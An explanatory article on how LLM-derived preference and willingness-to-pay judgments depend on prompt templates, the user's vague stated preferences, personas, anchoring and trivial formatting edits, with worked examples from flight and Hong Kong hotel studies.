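# How LLM preference judgments depend on the prompt and the user's stated preference, and how far test results generalise

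## What is an LLM preference judgment, and what goes into the prompt?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and produces text in reply. An LLM preference judgment is the model's answer when software asks it what a particular person wants, such as which of two flights she would choose or the most she would pay for one of them. The person does not answer these questions herself. She usually writes a sentence or two about her priorities, and the model infers the answers from that.

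Developers want these judgments because software needs details to act on, and people find supplying them tedious. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes consumers increasingly leaving searching, comparing and buying to AI agents, which can do little of this until consumers tell them something about themselves. The same problem arises in combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles of goods, because even a modest number of goods can be combined into more bundles than anyone would want to price. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), Huang, Lock and colleagues put an LLM between the bidder and the auctioneer. In their experiments, the most promising design came close to an efficient allocation with a fifth of the queries that classical methods needed.

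An LLM preference judgment can take the form of a dollar figure, such as $260 for the user's limit on a flight. A program can store that figure and calculate with it as if it were a measurement. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this is sound, that is, whether the dollar figures that one model returns for one stated preference all fit a single scale of value. The audit covers six models and three kinds of purchase: flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

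### From a sentence to a choice

The user first states what she wants, which is called the preference utterance. Software inserts the utterance and descriptions of the options into a prompt template, a fixed wording with gaps. The model returns a number or a choice. The software uses one or more of these answers to work out a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the user likes better. It then uses the function to rank the options, recommend one or buy one.

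LISTEN, a system for picking one item from a long list, is a good example (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *LISTEN to Your Preferences*). One of its test cases has 903 flights from Chicago to New York. The prompt begins by giving the model the persona of an expert in scheduling air travel. The user's priorities come next. Two adults want a weekend in New York; they can't leave before 12:30 on the Friday, will pay no more than $400 a ticket, much prefer a direct flight and slightly prefer to avoid Newark. The prompt then defines the attributes in the data. For example, one column holds the distance between the arrival airport and the place where the customer would like to be. The candidate flights, which the paper calls solutions, follow, and the prompt ends with instructions about the format of the reply.

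Only one of those five parts comes from the user. The developer writes most of the rest, and the developer's parts can include preferences too. For example, the flight definitions mark a shorter duration as better, whatever the user has written. In the stricter of two headphone prompts, the user wants at least one Sennheiser model among the recommendations, but the definitions in the same prompt set the brand's weight to zero.

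LISTEN can run in two modes. In LISTEN-U the model writes the utility function. It reads the utterance and returns a weight for each numerical attribute, and the software scores every item with a linear formula,

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d,

where each *a* is an attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and each *w* is its weight. The software takes the item with the highest score and shows it to the model in its original units, with the text fields that the formula leaves out. The model criticises this provisional winner and proposes new weights, the software scores the whole list again, and the cycle repeats until the budget of calls runs out. A brand can therefore influence the model's criticism of the current favourite, although it never enters the score.

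LISTEN-T draws a random batch of items and has the model name the best one, without writing a formula. It repeats this with fresh batches, then holds a playoff among the batch winners. In the main experiments, Jovine and colleagues allowed 25 calls and batches of 32, which makes 24 batches and one playoff. With 903 flights to draw from, roughly two in five are never shown to the model. The method still relies on an implicit utility function. Treating the playoff winner as the best flight assumes that it would also beat the flights that lost to the other finalists, and so that the model's choices follow one stable ordering.

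In other systems, the model's judgments affect the final decision less directly. In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the model asks the user open questions and then labels which outcome in each pair the user would prefer. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates utility along with its own uncertainty, turns those labels into a utility function and helps to select what to try next. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) presents PEBOL, which keeps a probability distribution over how much the user likes each item. After each dialogue turn, a language model estimates how well each item's description fits what the user has just said she likes, and the software uses these estimates to update the distributions.

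### Items, offers and dollars

In their audit, Ford and colleagues treat price separately from everything else about an item. An item is a described thing without a price, such as a five-hour Delta flight. An offer is an item with a listed price, such as that same flight at $220. The user's willingness to pay (WTP) for an item is the highest price she would pay for it.

Researchers can infer WTP from a model's choices or ask the model for a dollar figure. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models act as travel assistants and choose between options on a user's behalf. They fitted a multinomial logit model, in which an option's chance of being chosen rises with its utility, and used it to estimate the WTP that the choices implied for a given feature. This method requires prices that vary between questions and an assumption about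 how choices depend on utility. Asking for the dollar figure directly requires neither, but Ford and colleagues point out that it involves a stronger claim, because a dollar in one answer must mean the same as a dollar in another.

What ties the dollars together is an assumption that economists call quasi-linear utility. An offer is worth the dollar value of the item minus its price:

U(x, p) = U(x) − p.

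Here *x* is the item, *p* its listed price and U(x) the item's worth to the user in dollars. Price serves as the common unit, or numeraire, so different kinds of answer can be compared in dollars. Without such a unit, it would be hard to define agreement between them. For example, LILO can collect its judgments as labels on pairs or, in a variant, as probabilities between 0 and 1 that the user would be satisfied, and there is no fixed way to convert a probability of 0.7 into a label on a pair.

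Under quasi-linearity, every extra dollar reduces the user's utility by the same amount, so a fare rise from $399 to $401 matters exactly as much as one from $199 to $201. For the traveller in LISTEN's Chicago example, who has a ceiling of $400, the first rise would matter more. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out binding budgets, wealth effects (a person's valuations changing as she gets richer or poorer), and cases where no finite sum would make up for a difference.

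They assume almost nothing about the items themselves, though. Each item gets its own number, and no formula links that number to the item's features. LISTEN-U shows the problem with using a linear formula instead. The strict headphone utterance demands a battery life of at least 30 hours, but a linear formula can only treat 29 hours as slightly worse than 30. Jovine and colleagues measured the difficulty by generating 10,000 random linear formulas and counting how often the top-scoring item was one that a human had ranked among the best. The share was 5.5% for the strict utterance. When they softened the must-haves into preferences, it rose to 24.4% and LISTEN-U performed markedly better. In the audit, headphones with 29 and 30 hours of battery life can have any two values, so if the answers still don't fit, the reason can't be an oversimplified formula over battery life and weight.

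### What each query should return

Ford and colleagues asked the models two kinds of question. In an item query, the prompt names one item without a price, and the model gives the most the user would pay for it. In an offer-pair query, the prompt names two offers, and the model gives the change in the second offer's price, positive or negative, that would make the user indifferent between them. Both kinds of prompt also contain the utterance.

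Take the item query first. Utility has no natural zero, so let buying nothing count as zero. Call the answer *v*. At a price of *v* the user is exactly indifferent between taking the item and going without, which means

U(x) − v = 0, and so v = U(x).

A correct answer to an item query is thus the item's utility in dollars. For the offer-pair query, let the first offer be item *x* at price *p* and the second be item *y* at price *q*, and let *r* be the amount added to *q*. Indifference after the change means that

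U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p,

and solving for *r* gives

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

The right-hand side is the second offer's value net of its price, minus the first offer's value net of its price. If *r* is positive, the user prefers the second offer at the listed prices, and it could cost more and still match the first. If *r* is negative, the second offer's price would have to fall for it to match the first.

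Suppose a user is looking at two flights.

| | Listed price | Worth to the user | Worth minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight X | $200 | $260 | $60 |
| Flight Y | $300 | $340 | $40 |

The two item queries should return $260 for X and $340 for Y. The offer-pair query from X to Y should return 40 − 60, or −$20. Y is worth $80 more to her than X but costs $100 more, so it is the worse offer. Its price would have to fall to $280 to leave her $60 better off, as X does. The query from Y to X should return +$20.

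If the model returns $260 and $340 for the flights taken singly but +$10 for the pair, no two values for X and Y reproduce all three answers. The closest compromise, $250 and $350, misses each answer by $10. Software that relies on the item queries will book X, while software that relies on the offer-pair query will book Y. Ford and colleagues found disagreements between the two kinds of query in all six models, though most were not large enough to switch the preferred offer.

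The equations' results depend on interpreting the answers correctly. The prompt semantics consist of what a template asks and the rule by which software turns the reply into a utility or a difference of utilities. For the item query, Ford and colleagues' measurement model assumes that the alternative is buying nothing, but the prompt doesn't say so. A person who has to be in New York on Saturday and knows of another decent flight for $250 might refuse to pay much more than that for any flight, however much the trip is worth to her. If a model answered the same way, its values would be too low. Comparisons between items would still be correct if every value were too low by the same amount, because the constant cancels when one value is subtracted from another. They would become unreliable if the assumed alternative changed from one question to the next.

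A model can return different numbers for the same prompt, so Ford and colleagues sent every query 15 times and averaged the answers. An average that stays $30 off after many repetitions is evidence against consistency, but a single stray $265 is not. They also sent each query in a fresh prompt, without the earlier questions or replies. When the model prices flight Y, its price for X is not in the prompt, so any agreement between the two must come from how it reads the utterance and the items.

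### Consistency, fidelity and generalisation

A set of answers is representable, or self-consistent, if one utility function reproduces them all. The earlier answers of $260, $340 and −$20 meet this condition, but so do $360, $440 and −$20. If the flights are really worth $260 and $340 to the user, an agent working from the higher figures could buy her flight X at $350 and leave her $90 worse off than if she had stayed at home. A model's answers have fidelity if they match the ones the person would give, which can be checked only by asking the person. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so their audit measures only consistency. However, if the user's own preferences fit a quasi-linear utility function and the model's answers are inconsistent, at least one of those answers must be wrong about her, although the test can't show which.

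Three consistent answers about flights X and Y don't show what the model would return for a third flight, or for the same two flights under a reworded template. Ford and colleagues therefore state that even a set of answers that passed would be representable only for the items, queries and prompt semantics in the audit.

The utterance is one of those limits. In one of the audit's flight utterances, the user says that "keeping the fare low is my main priority"; in another, she puts a short trip first and will pay somewhat more for it. A model could value a five-hour flight at $260 under one utterance and $330 under the other without contradicting itself, because the two utterances describe different preferences and should produce different numbers. Ford and colleagues therefore fit a separate utility function for each utterance and do not treat values as comparable across utterances. Likewise,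 if a user rewrites her request in deployed software, the utility function fitted to the old wording describes a preference she no longer states, and the program has to ask its questions again.

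## How does the user's stated preference shape the number?

None of the nine utterances in the audit by Ford and colleagues contains a dollar amount. One, for example, is "Keeping the fare low is my main priority". Five use the phrase "somewhat more", for example to say what a traveller will pay for a shorter flight, but none gives a figure or an example of what the user has paid before. The model must still answer every query with a dollar amount, so it has to get the scale from elsewhere. It can draw on what it learned in training about typical fares and rents, the description of the item, and any price in the prompt.

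In an item query, the model must estimate from the description alone whether a five-hour Delta flight is worth $150 or $500 to this user. In an offer-pair query, the two prices suggest a range for the answer, even if the user would find both absurd.

### What the utterance leaves open

Suppose two travellers, Ana and Ben, each tell a shopping agent that they would pay somewhat more for a shorter flight. Ana means $15 per hour saved and Ben means $60. If both agents use the same template and the same flights, the two prompts are identical, so the model can't treat Ana and Ben differently. An average answer of $15 an hour would be right for Ana but far too low for Ben.

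In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) treat a prompting strategy as a function that turns each question into a prompt. They call the strategy ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers turn into the same prompt. Any model that answers one of those questions correctly must then get the other wrong, however capable it is. Gui and Toubia had market research in mind, but "what would Ana pay?" and "what would Ben pay?" are two such questions. A more informative utterance from the user can solve the problem.

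The utterance does carry some information. Let a user's satisfaction with an offer be v(x) − λp, where v(x) is how much she likes the item, in arbitrary units, and λ is how much she minds each dollar. Dividing by λ expresses the same preferences in dollars:

U(x, p) = v(x)/λ − p.

This is the quasi-linear form that the audit assumes, with v(x)/λ as the item's dollar value. A user who is more reluctant to spend money has a larger λ, so every item and every hour saved is worth fewer dollars to her. If two travellers like the flights equally, the more reluctant spender should therefore get lower figures, with a smaller gap between a five-hour flight and an eight-hour one. We may be able to infer the direction of that difference from what she says, but not whether an hour is worth $10 or $50 less to her.

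The word "somewhat" may not help much. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested how one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, turns such words into numbers. Each prompt told the model to increase the share of time that architects spend on innovation, using one of ten words such as "slightly", "somewhat" or "substantially", and the model had to set the new share. When the prompt gave no current share, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50% in all 30 runs for each word. The strongest words produced 70%.

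Tabach then added the current share to the prompt. Across all the values tested, the current share accounted for 78% of the variation in the ranked answers. In a separate test, the word accounted for 8%. When the current share was 75%, all ten words gave the same median answer, 80%. The word mattered more than the current share only when that share was 25% or lower. The answers bunched together partly because a share can't exceed 100%, a limit that dollar amounts don't have, and Tabach had no human answers for comparison. Still, a user who chooses "somewhat" over "slightly" may be making a distinction that the model's number does not reflect, and a price in the prompt may affect that number more than either word does.

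A human assistant might reply that one sentence isn't enough to go on, but in the audit only one of 27,000 replies lacked a usable number, and that reply was empty. Ford and colleagues chose their wording partly because it reliably produced numbers, so the count doesn't show what the models would do if the prompt allowed them to decline.

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models ranked preferences and asked questions that the rankings couldn't answer. For example, if someone ranks four items *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* from best to worst, the ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have *a* and *d* together or *b* and *c* together. On questions like this, the models almost always chose the bundle containing the single best item, even when it held one item and the alternative held twenty. Few replies mentioned that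 this was an assumption. An explicit "not enough information" option helped on some tasks, but on one of those tasks it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to pick that option when the question had an answer.

A model could take "my main priority" to mean that the user wants the cheapest flight whatever the others offer, or that the user dislikes high fares but will pay more for a large enough improvement. Only the second reading gives an hour saved a dollar value above zero.

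Software could ask the user which she means, but current agents are not very good at this. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work with simulated users, separates gaps the agent should ask about from gaps where the user is flexible. The strongest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time, though some scenarios also included preferences that were impossible to satisfy. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), shopping agents generally did well when they received the full preferences at the start, but none did as well by talking to users who had left some out.

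The developer can also put a scale in the prompt. A persona in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) includes the price the customer typically pays, between $18.98 and $22.93. GPT-5-mini referred to this usual spending when it explained its purchase probabilities for a pair of jeans. A purchase history of this kind could distinguish Ana from Ben.

Even a stated amount may not be meant literally. *CogGym* (2026) includes an experiment in which Fred, asked whether his new laptop was expensive, replies that it cost $51. People assigned only about 19% probability to exactly $51 and spread the rest over figures such as $500 and $1,000. GPT-5.2 assigned about 80% to $51, and Gemini assigned 100%. A model that takes numbers this literally may treat "$400 or so" as an exact limit.

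### What else changes when a price changes

Gui and Toubia's main argument is that researchers can't safely change one thing in a prompt and treat the change in the answer as its effect. This works with people because their other circumstances are already fixed. A survey respondent has an income and a memory of last week's prices before the researcher draws a price at random. For a simulated shopper, the model has to fill in these details, and it does so partly from the price the researcher is varying.

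To test this, Gui and Toubia used 40 supermarket products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. They first asked GPT-4o mini to fill in what the customer had last paid for the product. When the current price was higher, the model supplied a higher past price. The same happened with the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired.

Gui and Toubia then asked whether the customer would buy. Among about 1,000 American survey respondents, purchases fell as the price rose. The model's purchases rose at first and then fell, even when they left out the price of zero. Their explanation is that the prompt doesn't distinguish between how often people buy a product where it happens to cost $6 and how often they would buy it if someone set the price to $6 and changed nothing else. In ordinary sales data, a product that costs $6 may be of higher quality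 or sold in a more expensive shop, so the two rates differ.

The same thing could happen in an offer-pair query. The audit assumes that the listed prices don't affect what the items are worth. But the model might treat high fares as a sign of a richer traveller, and so value an hour saved at $20 when the fares in the prompt are near $200 and at $40 when they are near $500. Each answer might be reasonable, but no single utility function would reproduce both. Ford and colleagues didn't test whether such inferences caused the inconsistencies they found.

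Such inferences are sometimes reasonable, because airlines don't set fares at random and a more expensive ticket may well include a checked bag. An agent that takes this into account could serve its user better. But the inference causes problems when software stores the resulting number as the value of the flight and reuses it at another price.

A number can also pull an answer towards itself even when it is uninformative, which is called anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence of anchoring in LLMs' estimates, negotiations and decisions, including a finding that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. A model would probably have low confidence in a dollar figure inferred from a single vague sentence.

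The size of the effect varies. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), replacing an anchor of 10 with one of 65 raised GPT-2's expected answer by about 5 points in one version of the task and 12 in another. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and newer models may behave differently. Describing the user's character more fully may not reduce the effect. In the simulated price negotiations of *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), the personality traits given to the buyer did not correlate significantly with how strongly the seller's anchor affected the buyer.

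Specifying more of the user's circumstances leaves the model less to fill in, but Gui and Toubia found that this helped only up to a point. Adding demographic details improved the simulated demand curve without fully correcting it. When they also fixed the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers rarely follow price so strictly. In another test, as they expanded the description of each person from 14 variables to 30, the prediction error fell at first and then rose. They suggest that models give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions, which would explain both results.

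The remedy they favour is to tell the model that the price is drawn at random from a stated range. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large. An offer-pair prompt could similarly state that the listed prices are hypothetical and carry no information about the flights or the traveller. If the answers then varied less with the prices, that would suggest that the model had been drawing inferences from them.

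### Personas and past choices in the hotel experiment

Reusens and colleagues measured how information about the user changes the WTP implied by a model's choices. They took the hotel rooms from a 2015 study by Masiero, Heo and Pan, who estimated what guests at a Hong Kong hotel would pay for particular features. Each room has a city or harbour view, is on one of three floors, and costs between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night, in steps of HK$400. It may also come with hotel club access, wine and beer in the free minibar, a guest smartphone, and free cancellation.

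These features and prices combine into 480 possible rooms. Reusens and colleagues randomly paired them into 240 dilemmas, using each room once. They gave the dilemmas to Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Pro and told the models to decide for the user and reply only with A or B. They also tried four smaller models but excluded them, partly because these tended to pick the first option whatever it contained.

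Their logit model gives each room an estimated utility V, which is a sum of its features and its price, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus a constant for any general leaning towards A or B. The probability of choosing room A is

P(A) = exp(V_A) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)].

Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. Let b_k be the coefficient of a feature such as club access and b_price that of one Hong Kong dollar, which should be negative. Adding the feature raises V by b_k, and a price increase of *m* dollars changes it by b_price × m. The two cancel when

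m = −b_k / b_price,

and this *m* is the WTP for the feature. It is a property of the whole set of choices, since the model never names a price.

With no information about the user, all three models valued club access at well over the HK$437 that Masiero and colleagues had estimated for guests overall, and the harbour view at less than the guests' HK$771. Reusens and colleagues use the guests' figures as a reference for scale, not as correct answers.

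They then added a persona. The business traveller, whose "company is fully paying for everything", wants the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The student is on a leisure trip and wants their travel round the world to be "as budget-friendly as possible". The table gives the resulting WTP for club access, in Hong Kong dollars.

| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Hotel guests (2015) |
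|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 (all) |
| Business persona | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 (business) |
| Student persona | −190 | 160 | Always the cheapest room | 411 (leisure) |
| Student persona and three cheap past choices | 181 | 243 | Always the cheapest room | 411 (leisure) |

In other conditions, the prompt described the user's past choices. Three dilemmas in which she had taken the more expensive room multiplied the WTP for club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Llama's WTP for the harbour view rose almost 26-fold. Three cheap choices generally lowered the estimates. The effect of a single cheap choice was less predictable. One clear example of such a choice lowered every estimate for Llama and Gemini but raised most of them for GPT-4o.

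Reusens and colleagues' estimates also changed when they paraphrased the scenarios and when they changed the length of a feature's description. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, found that just calling the respondent a consumer could shift a model's choices.

### Why HK$92,562 is not a valuation

Taken literally, Gemini's figure means that the business traveller would pay an extra HK$92,562 a night for club access, at a hotel where the most expensive room costs HK$3,200. No dilemma in the experiment offered a saving of more than HK$1,600, so a figure this large comes from the division rather than from any single choice.

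In the business persona, the company pays for everything, so an extra dollar costs the user nothing and a sensible assistant would give price little weight. λ in the earlier formula is then close to zero, and dividing by it makes every dollar value very large. The logit model has the same problem, because its price coefficient is the denominator of every WTP.

Suppose club access adds 2 to a room's estimated utility. If the price coefficient is −0.002, the WTP is HK$1,000. At −0.0002 it is HK$10,000, and at −0.00002 it is HK$100,000. At zero the WTP is undefined, and at +0.00002 it is −HK$100,000. When the price coefficient is near zero, a few different choices among the 240 could therefore change the WTP from a huge positive number to a huge negative one.

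Reusens and colleagues don't report the coefficients for the business persona, so a near-zero price coefficient is an inference, but their other results support it. Gemini's WTP rose for all six features, from 26-fold for free cancellation to 131-fold for the smartphone, as would happen if the price coefficient, their common denominator, shrank towards zero. When the researchers combined the business persona with three expensive past choices, Gemini's price coefficient became positive and every WTP turned negative. They suggest that the model was treating a higher price as a sign of greater comfort. That may be right, but if the coefficient was already close to zero, a small change would have been enough to make it positive.

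The ratio of two WTPs avoids the unstable denominator, because the price coefficient cancels and leaves the ratio of the two features' coefficients. For Gemini, club access was worth 1.9 times as much as free cancellation without a persona and 8 times as much with the business persona. The ratio for business guests in the 2015 study was about 3.6. The persona therefore changed the features' relative value to Gemini by a factor of roughly four, while the WTP for the club rose by a factor of 109. The fourfold change is easier to justify, because free cancellation matters less to a traveller whose company bears the cost of a wasted booking.

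The student persona causes the opposite problem. Gemini always took the cheapest room, so the logit model's fit keeps improving as the price coefficient grows, and no finite estimate exists. The choices only limit the range of possible WTP values. Because prices move in steps of HK$400, a student who would pay HK$50 for club access makes the same choices as one who would pay nothing.

Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheapest room in over 95% of the 240 dilemmas, so the student paid extra in fewer than 12. Llama's estimated willingness to pay for club access was −HK$190, which would mean that the student prefers a room without it. Reusens and colleagues found this estimate statistically significant, so chance may not fully explain it, but they consider such values difficult to interpret.

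A user who previously chose a room costing HK$800 more than the alternative has shown that its advantages were worth at least HK$800 to her. Three such choices are a good reason to raise an estimate. But on this price list they can't show that anything is worth more than HK$1,600, whereas the multiplied figures for club access are between about HK$8,500 and HK$12,000. In their later choices, the models gave price much less weight than the three examples alone could justify.

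### Telling responsiveness from overreaction

The number should change somewhat with the user's stated preference. An assistant that valued club access at HK$849 for both the student and the business traveller would be ignoring what they had told it. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found something similar in judgments about design, where detailed personas produced much the same preferences as generic ones and the added detail did not systematically improve them.

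The direction of a change is fairly easy to check, since willingness to pay (WTP) for comfort should be higher when the company pays and lower when the user is on a tight budget. For club access, all available estimates moved that way. Judging the size of the change requires knowing how much people's answers change. In the 2015 study, business guests would pay 1.25 times as much for club access as leisure guests. GPT-4o's WTP for the business persona is about 80 times its WTP for the student persona.

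Some of that apparent overreaction is probably real, but the comparison is unfair because Masiero and colleagues' categories covered business and leisure guests in general, whereas the two personas describe extreme cases. A traveller whose employer pays for everything might take club access at any price on the list. To measure overreaction, researchers would have to give people the same descriptions and 240 dilemmas, then compare the shares of choices as well as the WTP ratios. They would also need larger price differences, and should report the price coefficient with its margin of error so that readers can see when the ratio is no longer informative.

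Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, show that models can respond to a profile by about the right amount. They gave descriptions of American households to vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and had them shop from pictures of shelves. In real purchase records, the store-brand share of purchases was 1.16 times as high for low-income households as for high-income ones. The simulated shoppers reproduced this ratio, although they learned about income only from the text. They also responded plausibly to price, buying about 1.1% less when it rose by 1%, which is between two human benchmarks of 0.7% and 2.6%. But differences between simulated groups correlated only weakly with the real differences, at 0.25 to 0.30. The study also measured purchases, so it doesn't show that a model can name a suitable dollar figure.

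It would be useful to test the audit's utterances on two groups of people. The first group would write or choose an utterance about their own trip, then answer the item and offer-pair queries. Their answers would show what users mean by such sentences and how widely people like Ana and Ben differ. The second group would see only the utterance and estimate what its author would pay, which is the model's task.

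Suppose people who write the time-focused utterance value a five-hour flight, on average, $40 more than people who write the price-focused one. If readers' estimates also rise by $40 and the model's rise by $200, the model is overreacting. If readers' estimates rise by $200 too, the utterances themselves are misleading, and the user needs to supply more information. Ford and colleagues' published results can't distinguish these cases, because they include no human answers and show how well one utility function fits under each utterance, not the average WTP.

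Developers can test whether a model applies a stated trade-off without recruiting human participants. They can write the trade-off into the utterance, as in "I will pay $20 for each hour saved", and then change the amount to $40 and $60. For two flights that differ only in length and price, the correct answer to an offer-pair query follows by arithmetic, and the value the model puts on an hour should double at $40 and triple at $60. When Tabach asked for exact allocations instead of vague increases, Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced them exactly. If a model passed the trade-off test but gave extreme figures for "somewhat more", the problem would be the amount it supplied when the user stated none, not its ability to apply a stated amount.

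## How much do the answers change when only the wording changes?

The model's answers should change when "somewhat more" is replaced with "$20 for each hour saved", because the new wording adds information. But "costs $200" and "is priced at $200" mean the same thing, and a human assistant would answer both versions the same way. If the model doesn't, the number the software stores depends partly on which phrase the developer happened to choose.

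A consistency test that uses a single template can't detect this problem, because the answers under each template may still fit one utility function.

### Presentation and information

Mohammadi distinguishes presentation edits, which only change how a question is presented, from interventions, which deliberately change its content. When the query is about a user, a presentation edit must not change the facts about the items or the user, or the meaning of the prompt. Adding a blank line meets this condition, but replacing "the most the user would pay" with "a fair price for the user" changes the meaning, because a traveller may think $200 is a fair price for a flight and still be willing to pay $300.

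Mohammadi left two edits out of the main tests because they arguably changed the question's meaning as well as its wording. One changed "do you prefer" to "would you choose", but a traveller may well prefer the faster flight and choose the cheaper one. The other changed "from Chicago to Atlanta" to "between Chicago and Atlanta", which no longer gives the direction of travel.

A longer description can add both information and praise. In one test in the hotel experiment, Reusens and colleagues added beautiful boats belonging to very famous people, and sunsets over the water, to the description of the harbour view. Some of the added text is information, since a guest could reasonably pay more for a view that reaches a long way. Calling the sunsets "the most beautiful" is closer to advertising. If WTP then rises, the test can't show how much of the rise each part caused.

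Researchers need to settle such cases before they see any answers. Suppose someone tries five rewordings and WTP moves under two of them. They could easily decide afterwards that those two slightly changed the question's meaning, call them informative and report that the model is stable. A researcher who hoped to show instability could do the reverse. Mohammadi therefore recommends writing down every planned edit in advance and stating whether it only rewords the question or should change the answer. Mohammadi calls choosing a wording for the result it gives "prompt hacking", whether or not it is deliberate. A developer who adjusts a template until the dollar figures look sensible is doing much the same thing.

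### Why repeating a prompt can't reveal the problem

For a given model and settings, the exact text of the prompt determines the probability of every possible reply. Sending the same prompt again draws another reply from the same distribution. Averaging enough repeats gives a good estimate of the mean answer to that prompt, but it doesn't show how the model would answer a different wording.

Suppose a model's answers to an item query average $262 under one template and $281 under a reworded one, each with a standard deviation of $20. With 15 replies, the number used in the audit, each average has a standard error of about $5. With 1,000 replies, the standard error falls to about 60 cents, but the $19 gap remains. A researcher who used only the first template would get a precise estimate of $262 without detecting the gap.

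Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, can make its answers look more stable than they are. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same reply every time it gets the same prompt, even if rewording the prompt would change the answer.

### Invisible characters and a $150 price change

Mohammadi first circulated the study in 2024. The current version, from 2026, tests four models with public weights: Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, 31B and 12B. Public weights let researchers read the exact probability of each reply instead of estimating it from a sample, so chance variation between replies can't explain a difference. Qwen is a partial exception because its scores varied slightly with how the software ran the model, so small differences in its scores mean little.

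In the main example, Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes two. The model is asked which one "you" prefer and must answer A or B without reasoning first. The example therefore tests how a model responds to a prompt, not how well it represents a particular user.

With the original wording, Muse Glimmer chose the cheaper flight with probability 0.438. Mohammadi then inserted four zero-width spaces (invisible characters that mark where a line may break) after the question. The probability rose to 0.531, which made the cheaper flight the model's more likely answer. A fifth zero-width space brought it to exactly 0.500. For Gemma 4 12B, adding five blank lines lowered the probability of the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593.

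Mohammadi chose these two cases to show that such changes can happen, so their size may not be typical. But for Muse Glimmer and both Gemma models, extra line breaks had some effect on the answers to all 16 flight questions in the study.

To judge how large such effects are, Mohammadi compared ten presentation edits with a real change, raising or lowering Flight A's price by $150. Four of the edits changed words, for example "Flight" to "Option". The other six changed only the formatting, for example by putting a semicolon after each price instead of a comma. The study measures the effects in log-odds,

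log-odds of A = ln[P(A) / P(B)],

which are zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. The next table follows from the effects that Mohammadi reports for Muse Glimmer. It gives the probability of choosing Flight A, with the log-odds in brackets.

| | Flight A at $200 | Flight A at $350 |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.438 (−0.25) | 0.029 (−3.50) |
| All ten edits | 0.562 (+0.25) | 0.095 (−2.25) |

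Raising the price lowers the log-odds by 3.25 under the original wording but by 2.50 after the edits. Together, the price change and the edits move the log-odds from −0.25 to −2.25, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to the price because the amount depends on which change comes first. If the price changes first, it accounts for −3.25 and the edits then add 1.25. If the edits come first, they add 0.50 and the price accounts for −2.50.

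The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each change's effect over the possible orders of making the changes. Here the price change is credited with (−3.25 − 2.50)/2 = −2.875, and the edits, treated as a single change, with (1.25 + 0.50)/2 = 0.875. These add up to the total change of −2.00. Mohammadi calculated a separate credit for each of the ten edits, which required scoring all 2,048 combinations of the edits and the price change.

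For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten wording edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the 16 flight questions. For the Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the ten edits combined on three quarters of the questions. These totals ignore the direction of each effect, so they overstate the effect of wording when edits partly cancel out. For Muse Glimmer on the main question, with the price held at $200, the credits of the ten edits sum to 1.16 ignoring sign, but making all ten changes moves the log-odds by only 0.50. A single edit also has much less effect than the price change. Across the 16 questions, Muse Glimmer's median credit was 1.51 for the price change and 0.33 for the strongest edit.

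The four invisible characters moved Muse Glimmer's log-odds by about 0.375, roughly a ninth of the effect of the $150. They reversed the answer because the model was already close to undecided. At $350, Flight A costs the same as Flight B and takes three hours longer, and the ten edits together leave the probability of choosing Flight A below 0.1. Likewise, in the ten of the 16 questions with a plainly better flight, every model chose that flight every time, with a probability above 0.9.

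A model can give two options nearly equal probabilities even when the choice matters to the user. Ana, who values an hour at $15, would lose $105 by taking Flight B, because she would pay an extra $150 to save time worth $45 to her. Ben, who values an hour at $60, would gain $30. If the model is undecided between the two flights, a blank line in the prompt could make it pick the wrong flight for either of them.

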